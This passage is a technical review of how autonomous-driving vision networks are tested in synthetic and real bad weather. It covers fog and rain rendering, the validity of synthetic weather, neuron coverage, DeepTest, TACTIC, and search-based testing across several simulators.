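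*AutoMT* also requires lower speeds in bad weather. Its developers asked 15 licensed drivers to judge whether the networks' responses were reasonable in 118 test cases. The drivers' judgments matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8%, the drivers accepted a response that the relation counted as a violation, and in 19% they objected to a response that had passed. By the drivers' standard, about a third of the reported violations were false alarms. These figures also cover red lights, pedestrians and other changes, and the drivers often disagreed among themselves.

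In one of the false alarms, the network kept its speed in snow, and the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough for that. It is hard to say whether the drivers were right without knowing how far ahead they could have seen or how slippery the road was. *AutoMT* bases the required slowdown on the spread of the tested networks' own predictions, so its threshold doesn't reflect visibility or slipperiness.

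Snow can also change the correct steering angle. Baresi and colleagues left snowy weather out of their tests because lower friction might call for different steering on the same road. Suppose packed snow limits the car's acceleration to 2 m/s² in any direction. Taking a bend of 250 m radius at 25 m/s requires 25² / 250 = 2.5 m/s² sideways, so no steering angle will keep the car on its path. It has to slow to about 22 m/s before the bend. Where snow hides the lane markings, drivers may also follow the tracks of earlier cars instead of the middle of the lane. The steering relation is most likely to hold in light fog, which hardly affects grip and leaves nearby markings visible.

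## How well synthetic weather stands in for real weather

Researchers judge synthetic weather by three standards: whether it looks real, whether training on it improves a network's performance in real weather, and whether it makes a network fail where real weather would. Synthetic weather is valid for testing only if it meets the third standard. The other two are easier to measure, and papers often present them as evidence that the images are good enough for testing.

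Synthetic fog that looks realistic can be a worse test of a detector than fog that looks fake. Suppose detector A finds 60 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and detector B finds 80. In obviously fake fog from a crude filter, A finds 55 and B finds 75, which correctly shows that B is better and comes close to the true failure rates. An image generator produces fog that convinces most viewers but is thin around people, so both detectors find 95. Testing on the generated images would hide the difference between the detectors and how often they miss pedestrians in real fog, although the images might still be useful for training.

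In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people overwhelmingly preferred the fog from a program called Clear2Fog, but detectors trained on it did not do significantly better than those trained on fog with unnatural colours. The paper's explanation is that people judge a picture by its overall colour and consistency, while detectors learn the features that identify objects.

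*A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of evidence that could justify using synthetic images in a safety argument: people find them similar to real ones, algorithms respond to them similarly, and training on them improves results in real weather. The list doesn't include whether algorithms make the same mistakes on synthetic and real images. The closest item is the second, which the paper tests partly with a classifier trained to name the weather in real photographs. The classifier labelled over 91% of the thicker synthetic fog as fog, but it also labelled the heavier versions of the most complete rain effect as fog. Even a correct label would show only that a network recognises the synthetic weather, not that it makes the same mistakes as in real weather.

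### Whether the weather looks real

Ruck and colleagues compared six programs on the same 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC. Two were rule-based image libraries and four were generative editors that follow written instructions. Each program added fog, rain, snow and night to every photograph.

The researchers used three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a jury. Each model compared the altered picture with the original and accepted it only if the new condition was convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The researchers also used the image network CLIP to measure how much the altered pictures differed from real photographs of the same condition.

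| Program | Type | Accepted by the jury | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | Generative | 94.8% | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Generative | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | Generative | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | Rule-based | 26.3% | 201.5 |
| albumentations | Rule-based | under 26% | 299.6 |

The jury accepted pictures from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as pictures from the best rule-based library. The gap was smallest in fog, where the acceptance rates were 62% and 64% for the two libraries and 74% for Flux. In snow, the jury accepted only 3% of the pictures from albumentations. Neither library uses a depth map, so these results provide little evidence about the fog law or the rain renderer, which Ruck and colleagues did not test.

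The jury accepted 93.3% of real photographs taken in rain and 91.7% of those taken in snow, compared with 93.3% and 92.5% of Qwen's pictures. These similar rates don't show that the pictures are indistinguishable from real photographs, because the Gemini judge accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of all the altered pictures. It detected something that the more lenient judges missed or did not penalize. The generators may also have produced heavier, more obvious weather than the light rain and patchy snow in some real photographs. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank programs, not as absolute measures, and they did not check the jury against human viewers.

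The reasons for rejection matter as much to a tester as the rates. When the jury rejected a picture from imgaug, it was almost always because the weather looked false. When it rejected one from GPT-Image-1, the only reason in 74% of cases was that the scene had changed. Each program received 480 judgements, so this happened in about 50 of them, or one in ten. For Qwen, the figure is about one in thirty. The labels on these pictures may now be wrong, so output from the more convincing programs needs checking.

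### Whether training on it helps in real weather

Assion and colleagues made 35 altered versions of a set of 1,820 clear photographs from BDD100K, using seven effects at five strengths each. They took a segmentation network trained on BDD100K, trained it further on each version separately, and scored each resulting network on real rain images from ACDC. They did the same with 15 versions made with albumentations.

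| Effect added to the training images | Score on real rain, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 50.7 |
| Rain streaks | 51.4–52.1 |
| Wet street, with lens drops at the top two strengths | 50.7–51.6 |
| Puddles | 50.4–50.8 |
| Streaks, wet street, lens drops and fog combined | 48.4–50.8 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 50.7–51.3 |
| Rain from albumentations | 48.1–51.1 |

The best result is a gain of 1.4 points, which the paper reports as 2.8% because it divides by the original score. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the researchers kept the best of 30 successive versions of the network from each training run, judged on the same ACDC images they used for the final result. None of the 50 runs used the unaltered photographs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training and the choice of version rather than from the synthetic weather.

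One version of the training images with added sunshine improved the score on real rain by 0.6 points, more than any version with puddles or the combined rain effect. The most complete imitation of rain lowered the score at its heavier settings. A better score on real rain is therefore poor evidence that the training images resembled rain, since they may help just by adding variety.

Gong, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Analogical Image Translation for Fog Generation*, compared physics-based fog with learned fog. Their program, AnalogicalGAN, learns from computer-generated street scenes that exist in matching clear and foggy versions, then adds fog to real photographs. For every pixel it produces two values, m and n, and calculates

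foggy pixel = m × clear pixel + n

The fog law has the same form, with m = t and n = A(1 − t). A physics-based program calculates m and n from a depth map and an estimate of the airlight. AnalogicalGAN predicts them from the photograph, although depth maps also guide its training.

In one study, researchers added fog to Cityscapes images with four programs, retrained two segmentation networks on each resulting set, and tested them on real fog images from Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving. These test sets have only 40 and 101 labelled images, respectively, so small differences in the results mean little.

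| Fog used in retraining | RefineNet, Foggy Zurich | RefineNet, Foggy Driving | BiSeNet, Foggy Zurich | BiSeNet, Foggy Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 44.3 | 16.1 | 27.2 |
| Physics-based (Foggy Cityscapes) | 36.9 | 46.1 | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| CycleGAN | 40.5 | 47.7 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| MUNIT | 39.1 | 47.8 | 26.0 | 30.5 |
| AnalogicalGAN | 42.3 | 47.5 | 28.4 | 30.8 |

Training with AnalogicalGAN's fog gave larger gains than training with physics-based fog in all four comparisons. MUNIT's fog also gave larger gains in all four, and CycleGAN's did in three. Yet Gong and colleagues found that MUNIT and CycleGAN gave cars the artificial colours of the computer-generated scenes and, unlike the physics-based method, drew fog that didn't thicken properly with distance.

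Poor depth maps explain at most part of this. When the researchers repeated the comparison on computer-generated scenes with exact depth, AnalogicalGAN's lead on Foggy Zurich shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5 for RefineNet but grew from 3.4 to 3.7 for BiSeNet.

Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024), in *Time to Shine*, generated whole scenes instead of altering photographs. They used ChatGPT to write descriptions of cars in strong fog, rain or snow, and Midjourney to turn these into pictures. From about 18,000 pictures they chose 1,538 and drew boxes around the cars by hand. They trained four detectors on 512 clear photographs plus either 512 more clear photographs or 512 Midjourney pictures of one kind of weather. They did this with and without simple overlays of fog, snowflakes, streaks or drops.

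Ruck and colleagues report that training with Midjourney pictures significantly improved car detection in real bad weather, while training with weather overlays on clear photographs did little and sometimes made detection worse. But the comparison gave Midjourney an advantage. In the main experiment, each added photograph had only a 25% chance of getting an overlay, so each pass through the training data included about 128 pictures with overlays, compared with 512 from Midjourney. The Midjourney scenes were also more varied than those in the real datasets, by the researchers' measure, and variety can improve detection regardless of the weather shown.

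Pictures like these may be useful for training, but they can't be used in the test described at the start. They have no seed image, so there is no clear-weather output to compare against and no label to reuse.

### Retraining and testing with the same weather

Some papers report that a network retrained on synthetic weather does better on more weather from the same program. This is circular, because the network may have learned patterns specific to the program's output instead of learning to handle fog.

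The flat filter described earlier keeps 40% of the contrast at every distance. A network could learn to undo it by multiplying all contrast by 2.5, and it would then do as well in the filter's fog as in clear weather. The same correction would be wrong in real fog, where contrast falls with distance. If visibility is 100 m, a dark car that differs from the road by 40 brightness levels in clear weather differs by 30 levels at 10 m and 9 levels at 50 m. The network would change these differences to about 74 and 22 instead of restoring both to 40.

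A better formula doesn't remove the problem, because the fog law can be run backwards. If t and A are known, J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t recovers the clear picture, apart from rounding. In *STEREOFOG*, Pollak and Menon (2023) trained networks to remove fog and got nearly perfect results on three sets of computed fog. They then took 10,067 pairs of pictures with two identical cameras side by side, one of them behind a small chamber of real fog. A network trained and tested on these pairs did clearly worse, averaging 0.76 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the lightest fog it reached about 0.8, compared with 0.95 for computed fog.

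Real fog was harder to remove than synthetic fog, partly because of the test conditions. The chamber fog was denser on the whole, and the cameras were cheap. The fog also sat directly in front of the lens, so unlike fog on a road, it obscured near objects as much as distant ones.

The same caution applies to DeepTest's retraining and to *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), where retraining on rendered rain raised a detector's score in heavier rendered rain from 55.4% to 62.4%. In the rain-rendering study by Tremblay and colleagues, retraining helped far less in real rain than in synthetic rain. Testing with a different program's weather partly addresses the problem, but two programs based on the same formula leave out the same things. Real photographs that were not used to train or choose the network are a much better check.

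### Whether networks fail in the same places

Few studies have compared how networks perform in synthetic and real weather, and the main ones compare average scores rather than individual failures. Both larger studies take their real-weather images from the ACDC dataset, which also includes night scenes and pairs each labelled image with a photograph of the same place in clear weather.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) collected 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes and scored each one on synthetic weather and on the matching real weather from ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the synthetic ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

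The study's own images came from two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, which generated new street scenes from Cityscapes label maps and a short text prompt such as "in fog". The study also tried a GAN, the Foggy Cityscapes program and the common-corruption fog filter.

| Images used to predict real scores | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-corruption filter | 0.70 | – | – |
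| Clear Cityscapes photographs | 0.78 | – | – |
| Foggy Cityscapes program | 0.82 | – | – |
| GAN | – | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Networks that are good in clear weather tend to be good in fog too, so scores on clear photographs already have a correlation of 0.78 with scores in real fog. The simple filter gave a lower correlation, so someone choosing a network for fog would have done better to test it on the unaltered photographs. Physics-based fog did only slightly better than clear photographs, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did no better. Synthetic pictures were more useful for snow, where they predicted the real scores much better than clear photographs did.

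These results also show that how realistic synthetic rain looks is a poor guide to its value for testing. The GAN's rain images were further from real rain images than unaltered Cityscapes photographs were, as measured by Fréchet inception distance (223 against 188), but testing on them still predicted the networks' scores in real rain well.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using all 15 common corruptions at the middle strength. The average score over the 15 correlated at 0.759 with the score on ACDC, and they concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. But most of the 15 are not weather effects, and they did not check whether scores on clear photographs would have predicted the ACDC scores just as well. The correlation may be high mostly because some networks are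 better than others in general.

For single effects, synthetic snow had a correlation of 0.867 with real snow, although the two look quite different. Real fog had a correlation of only 0.349 with synthetic fog, but 0.680 with synthetic frost, which overlays the photograph with pictures of ice crystals. A tester using this set would therefore have learned more about real fog from the frost filter than from the fog filter. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also presents synthetic corruptions as a proxy for real conditions, but it comes from the same research group, so it is not independent confirmation.

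It isn't clear why the common-corruption fog filter had a correlation of 0.70 in one study and 0.349 in the other. The teams tested different sets of networks, which may explain the gap, since correlations tend to be higher when the networks range from very weak to very strong. The filter is a weak guide to real fog at either value.

Synthetic fog can also be much too mild or too harsh even when scores in synthetic and real fog correlate highly. If three networks score 60, 50 and 40 in real fog and 75, 70 and 65 in synthetic fog, the correlation is exactly 1. The synthetic fog ranks the networks correctly but makes them all look much safer than they are. Averages over all classes also hide differences between classes. In Loiseau and colleagues' foggy pictures, the correlation was 0.73 for cars and 0.56 for people, but only 0.27 for riders and 0.25 for motorcycles.

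These figures don't carry over to other kinds of network, because both teams tested only segmentation. DetecBench tested object detectors but used no real bad weather. Ruck and colleagues report that von Bernuth and colleagues found a similar loss of detection performance in synthetic and real snow and fog, but the detectors may have missed different objects in each. None of this work provides comparable evidence for steering networks, the subject of DeepTest and DeepRoad.

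A more direct experiment would add fog to ACDC's clear photographs and check whether a network makes the same errors as in the real fog photographs of the same places. Neither team did this. ACDC has no labels for the clear photographs. The cars and pedestrians also differ between the two drives, so only fixed things such as roads and buildings would be comparable. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points to a newer dataset, CATS-V2V, which has ten drives at each of ten places in varying weather and light. Such recordings are rare because, as *FogDrive* notes, nobody can schedule fog, and foggy recordings usually have no clear view of the same scene to match.

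### How Waymo says it validates driving in bad weather

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in its October 2025 blog post *Creating an all-weather Driver* that its system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that engineers were extending it to snow. They validate the system through real-world driving, closed-course tests and large-scale simulation.

The company reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. On closed courses, its engineers deliberately create extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice. They use simulation to keep testing after winter and to cover rare events, such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.

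Waymo also combines its cameras with radar and laser scanners, and says the car slows down when it detects poor grip. Its tests therefore cover a whole vehicle and its responses rather than a single camera network. The post does not mention adding weather to photographs. It also gives no failure rates or comparison between simulated and real weather, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well Waymo's simulations predict what happens on the road.

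## What test generation searches for: coverage, prediction error or collisions

A tester who can adjust the density of fog can make far more images from a few thousand seed images than anyone could run and check, so the tester needs a way to choose which ones to make. Tian and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues simply added weather to their seed images. Alternatively, a search algorithm can try some candidates, score them with a fitness function and make new candidates from those that score best. The fitness function determines what the search finds. Researchers have used it to measure how many of a network's units the images activate, how much the network's output changes, and how close a simulated car comes to a pedestrian.

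### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, because a line that never ran may contain a bug. This doesn't help with a neural network, which runs the same code on every image. What differs is how strongly each of the network's units, or neurons, responds. Pei, Cao and colleagues, who developed DeepXplore in 2017, therefore proposed neuron coverage:

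neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test image activates / all neurons in the network

Tian and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output, rescaled against the rest of its layer, is above 0.2. For neurons that produce a grid of values, one for each part of the image, they use the average. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and a clear photograph activates 400 of them. A rotated copy activates 420, including 370 that the original also activated. Together the two images activate 450 neurons, so coverage is 45%.

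Tian and colleagues assume that a network behaves similarly on images with similar neuron coverage. If so, an image that activates new neurons tests behavior that earlier images did not.

### DeepTest's greedy search

DeepTest's search algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the seed images in a pile and take the top one.
2. Pick two changes, such as blur and rotation, choose a random strength for each and apply both to the image. If some changes have already raised coverage on this image, take the first of the two from those.
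3. Run the network on the result. If it activates any neuron that no earlier image activated, save it as a test image, remember the two changes, and put the new image on top of the pile.
4. If it activates nothing new, count a failed attempt. After a set number of failed attempts, take the next image from the pile.
5. Stop when the pile is empty.

The search is greedy because it keeps whatever immediately raises coverage and never reverses a choice. Tian and colleagues ran it on 100 seed images. For comparison, they applied seven changes to the same seeds, one at a time and at ten settings each, which produced 7,000 images.

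| Network | 100 seed images | 7,000 images with one change each | Search | Images from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image-reading part) | 46% | 75% | 88% | 254 |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 221 |
| Rambo, first part | 44% | 57% | 64% | 864 for all three parts |
| Rambo, second part | 30% | 58% | 70% | |
| Rambo, third part | 97% | 97% | 98% | |

For Chauffeur, 254 images from the search covered more neurons than 7,000 images made without it. However, only the search combined changes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from checking coverage. A fairer comparison would have used random pairs of changes.

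The search shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred images and adjusted their contrast and brightness, but it didn't add fog or rain. The paper states that fog and rain also raise coverage, but the coverage experiments it describes measured only the seven changes used in the search. Images with fog or rain produced 82% of the failures in the team's main count, and images from the search produced 13%.

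The labels on the images produced by the search are also less reliable. The search can change each saved image again, so the changes accumulate, and the settings included rotations of up to 30° and magnification of up to six times. The team's filter for changes that might alter the correct steering angle works on one change at a time, so they could not apply it to these combinations.

### Whether higher coverage makes a better test

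Tian and colleagues checked whether coverage reflects a network's behaviour by measuring the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle across images. This correlation is 1 or −1 if ordering the images by coverage also orders them by steering angle, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three correlations are statistically significant, and they conclude that coverage is a good approximation of the variety in a network's behaviour. But significance is only evidence that a correlation is not zero, and a correlation of −0.10 means that coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in the rank order of Chauffeur's steering angles.

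Even a strong correlation between coverage and steering angle would not show that coverage helps to find errors, because a network could activate more neurons on sharp bends and still steer through them correctly. Reversing the sign of every weight in a steering network's last layer would make it steer right on left-hand bends, but coverage would hardly change because all the earlier neurons would respond as before.

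Rambo's high coverage in clear weather also did not mean that it had little left to test. The 100 unaltered photographs activated 79% of the neurons in its three parts combined, the highest share among the three networks, yet Rambo had by far the most failures in fog.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) later gave more direct evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal. They changed existing methods for fooling networks to also raise coverage. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others. The study did not test weather images.

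### Disagreement and invariance

DeepXplore searches for images on which several networks disagree. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the networks' outputs, then repeatedly adjusts the image to move one network's output away from the others'. It also favors changes that activate previously inactive neurons. The tester doesn't need to label the images, because the networks are compared with each other. But if all the networks miss the same pedestrian, the method won't detect the error. When the networks disagree, a person still has to decide which is wrong.

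VeriVis, which Pei and colleagues also presented in 2017, replaces the search with an exhaustive check. An image has a limited number of pixels, so rotating it by any angle in a given range can produce only a limited number of different pictures. VeriVis runs the network on all of them. If the output never changes, the network has passed for every angle in the range, which a search can't guarantee.

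The researchers define the required invariance as a safety property, so they call any change in output a safety violation. Every failure in DeepTest is a safety violation by that definition, though none is a collision or lane departure. Papers that tested only still images can therefore report thousands of safety violations.

### Searching for the worst weather

TACTIC, the tool that Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, developed, searches the style codes of the image translator MUNIT for the weather that causes the most trouble across a whole set of seed images. It scores each style s with this fitness function:

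F(s) = C(s) + D(s) / (D(s) + 1)

D(s) is the average change in the steering angle when MUNIT converts the seed images to style s. C(s) is the share of previously uncovered neuron behaviour that the new images cover. In one version of C(s), an image covers new behaviour when it pushes a neuron's output outside the range recorded on the training images.

The search starts with a random style and makes a variant of it. It repaints the seed images in the new style, runs the network and keeps whichever of the two styles scores higher. It stops after 100 attempts in a row without improvement, which takes about 15 hours. Li and colleagues ran it until they had four styles for each kind of weather, then applied each style to 5,614 Udacity images, giving 22,456 test images.

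The table shows how many of these images changed the steering angle of one network, Dave-orig, by more than 20°. "Best random styles" come from a search that uses the same fitness function but tries unrelated styles instead of variants. All figures are averages of ten runs.

| Weather | Four random styles | Best random styles | TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 45 | 188 | 3,480 |
| Snow by day | 198 | 749 | 3,397 |
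| Snow at night | 2,583 | 14,917 | 17,978 |

Four random rain styles produced errors in 0.2% of the images, while the four styles that TACTIC found produced errors in 15%. A tester who used only the random styles might have concluded that the network handled rain well.

Like the generators that Riccio and Tonella studied, the search may also reward bad images, because a style scores well if it makes MUNIT hide the road or change the direction of a bend. In night snow, 80% of TACTIC's images changed the steering by more than 20°, which might mean that the network is fragile or that the road is barely visible.

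Li and colleagues asked 34 people to compare synthetic and real driving images. In 44% of comparisons, they could not distinguish TACTIC's images from real ones. But the study used only 20 TACTIC images, and nobody checked whether the road had kept its shape. One style code can also combine light, clouds and the amount of rain, so testers can't tell from a failure which of them caused it.

### Searching for collisions in a simulator

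DeepTest, DeepXplore and TACTIC search for inputs that activate new neurons, make networks disagree or cause large changes in steering. They cannot search for collisions because none of them calculates where the car would go next. Search-based testing in a simulator can, because it varies the traffic situation and scores the outcome.

An early example is the work of Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that uses a camera and other sensor data to warn the driver about pedestrians. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, later repeated the study and described its design in detail. A car drives along a straight street in the simulator PreScan while a pedestrian crosses from the right. The search can change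 five settings:

| Setting | Range | In a fixed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 1–25 m/s | Set by the original drive and not visible in the picture |
| Pedestrian's starting distance ahead | 20–85 m | Fixed |
| Pedestrian's starting distance to the side | 2–15 m | Fixed |
| Pedestrian's direction | 40–160° | Fixed |
| Pedestrian's speed | 1–5 m/s | Not visible |

A tester can add fog to a photograph of a pedestrian 40 m away, but the photograph doesn't show how fast the car is moving. The car would reach the pedestrian in 4 seconds at 10 m/s and in 1.6 seconds at 25 m/s, yet failing to detect the pedestrian counts as the same error at either speed. The tester also can't make the pedestrian step out half a second later, which may decide whether the car hits them.

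According to Borg and colleagues, later simulator studies by the same group also varied the weather, the road shape and the background. Conditions usually stay the same throughout a simulated drive, but *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* presents MORLAT, which changes parts of the environment, such as weather and lighting, during the drive.

PeVi's search tries to minimise three quantities over each simulated drive:

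- the distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the distance between the pedestrian and the area ahead of the car in which PeVi should give a warning
- the time to collision, meaning how long the car and pedestrian would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction

### One generation of a search

This simplified example uses only the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Treat both as points and let the pedestrian cross at a right angle. The car drives at speed v, and the pedestrian starts x metres ahead and y metres to the side and walks at speed u. The smallest distance between them is then

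|x·u − y·v| / √(v² + u²)

In a real test the simulator would measure this distance. The search starts with four random scenarios:

| Scenario | Car's speed v | Distance ahead x | Distance to side y | Pedestrian's speed u | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m/s | 50 m | 5 m | 2 m/s | 4.90 m |
| B | 15 m/s | 60 m | 10 m | 2 m/s | 1.98 m |
| C | 20 m/s | 40 m | 8 m | 1 m/s | 5.99 m |
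| D | 14 m/s | 30 m | 6 m | 4 m/s | 2.47 m |

The algorithm selects parents by comparing scenarios in random pairs and keeping the better one from each pair.

In crossover, the parents exchange some of their values. Suppose they exchange car speeds. Child E is scenario B with a car speed of 14 m/s, which gives a smallest distance of 1.41 m. Child F is scenario D with a car speed of 15 m/s, which gives 1.93 m. Both children are better than either parent.

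In mutation, the algorithm makes small random changes. In E, it raises the pedestrian's speed from 2.0 to 2.2 m/s, and the distance falls to 0.56 m. In F, it starts the pedestrian 5 m to the side instead of 6 m, and the distance rises to 2.90 m.

The algorithm now ranks all six scenarios and keeps the best four (E, B, D and F) as the starting point for the next generation. In one generation, the smallest distance has fallen from 1.98 m to 0.56 m. Borg and colleagues count anything up to 1 m as a near miss.

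With three fitness functions, one scenario may have the smallest distance and another the shortest time to collision. The algorithm ranks one scenario above another only if the first is at least as good on all three functions and better on at least one. It returns a set of scenarios with different compromises among the three.

### What the simulator searches found

In the 2016 study, the search kept ten scenarios per generation and ran for 150 minutes. According to Borg and colleagues, it did better than random search and found scenarios in which PeVi failed. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) describes the group's next method, which used machine learning to guide the creation of new scenarios. This method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary evolutionary search and identified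 the conditions in which the system was likely to fail. In a separate study, *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) searched for failures that arise when a car's functions interfere with each other.

These searches can find a small distance even when the system under test has not failed. PeVi only gives warnings, and the simulated car ignores them, so the search can produce a collision just by timing the pedestrian's crossing. When Borg and colleagues repeated the study in PreScan, 396 of the 400 scenarios found by the search ended in a collision, but PeVi had detected the pedestrian in 171 of the 400. They counted a safety violation only in the other 229, where there was a collision or near miss and PeVi had not detected the pedestrian. The test is also not strictly closed-loop, because PeVi's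 warnings do not affect the next camera image.

In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) tested a lane-keeping system in a closed loop. They let it steer along roads in the simulator BeamNG and searched for road shapes that made it stray furthest from the centre of its lane. Their fitness function directly measures how well the system drives.

### Cost and artificial images

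Simulation is slow. Borg and colleagues ran the 150-minute search 40 times in each simulator to allow for chance, which took 100 hours per simulator. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each emergency-braking test in a detailed simulator took about 30 seconds, and each motorway test took more than five minutes. Running a network on one existing photograph takes a small fraction of that time, but searching over photographs can still be slow. TACTIC took 15 hours per weather style.

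Simulated images also look artificial. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, people judged the real photograph more realistic than the image from PreScan, the simulator used to test PeVi, in 86% of pairs. The figure was 94% for DeepTest's altered photographs, so starting with a real photograph doesn't guarantee a realistic image. A viewer's opinion is weak evidence of how a network will respond, but a camera network might still fail in a simulator because of the graphics, or pass because the simulated street is simple.

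### Simulators that disagree

A search in one simulator can also find failures that don't occur in another. Borg and colleagues tested this by moving the PeVi test to a second commercial simulator, Pro-SiVIC. They used the same search, the same warning system and a nearly identical street, with the buildings and shadows removed. The search found 229 safety violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

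| Result in the other simulator | 229 violations from PreScan | 236 violations from Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Still a safety violation | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still a collision or near miss, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 106 | 24 |

Two-thirds of the violations found in PreScan did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, while most of those found in Pro-SiVIC did recur in PreScan. This doesn't show which simulator is more realistic, because nobody ran the scenarios on a real road.

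The apparent causes also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, most violations involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only finding common to both was that PeVi performed badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more. An engineer who used only one simulator might have tried to fix a weakness that didn't appear in the other.

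Of the fitness functions, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area was the most consistent, and the time to collision was the least. In this set-up, the time to collision comes from simulated sensors, and the two companies modelled those sensors differently. Borg and colleagues recommend using fitness functions that depend as little as possible on such components and testing in more than one simulator.

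### Surrogates and simulator ensembles

A search can run faster with a surrogate, a fast model trained to predict a scenario's fitness from its settings. The search then runs the full simulation only where the prediction isn't reliable enough. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used neural networks this way in 2016, and Ul Haq, Shin and Briand developed the idea further in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*. But a surrogate also learns the simulator's mistakes, so it can't solve the problem of disagreement.

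A simulator ensemble runs each scenario in several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70 m road with three bends on which the same lane-keeping network stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. Their method, MultiSim, runs every candidate scenario in two simulators during the search and favours those that score badly in both, with similar scores.

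The researchers called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators they used. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method that searched in two simulators separately and merged the results reached 65%, so most of the improvement came from using a second simulator at all.

A failure is more credible when both simulators reproduce it, but they may share a simplification that causes it. Requiring agreement also discards a real failure if only one simulator models the sensor or road surface well enough to reproduce it. Running every scenario twice takes more computing time.

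### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

SimFusion, which Sorokin and colleagues published in 2026, combines a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, a scenario runs in the fast simulator if the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8 and in the slow one otherwise. The researchers then checked all failures from the fast simulator in the slow one.

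They tested two driving programs in three situations, giving each method the same amount of time. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per run.

| Situation | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

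Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. Many of these failures are variations on the same problem, because the pedestrian situation has only three adjustable settings. But when the researchers grouped similar failures, SimFusion had found more of the groups than any other method in all three situations.

Much of the gain seems to come from mixing the simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to predicting agreement. They also tested a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier, and SimFusion outperformed it by 17% for one driving program and 22% for the other. In the motorway situation, that implies about 36 failures per run with random choice, still more than twice as many as the slow simulator found alone.

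A pass in the fast simulator is also weak evidence of safety. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one program and 62.3% for the other, mostly because the scenario passed in both. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. When the researchers reran a sample of the fast simulator's passing scenarios in the slow one, 20% failed in the pedestrian situation and 16% in the motorway situation.

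The fast simulators are also poorly suited to weather testing because they give the driving program the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so fog can't hide a pedestrian from it. None of the three situations varied the weather, and in the pedestrian test even the slow simulator relied on laser-scanner data to detect obstacles. SimFusion speeds up the search for dangerous traffic situations, but a search for collisions caused by a camera network's errors in fog would still need a simulator that renders the fog.

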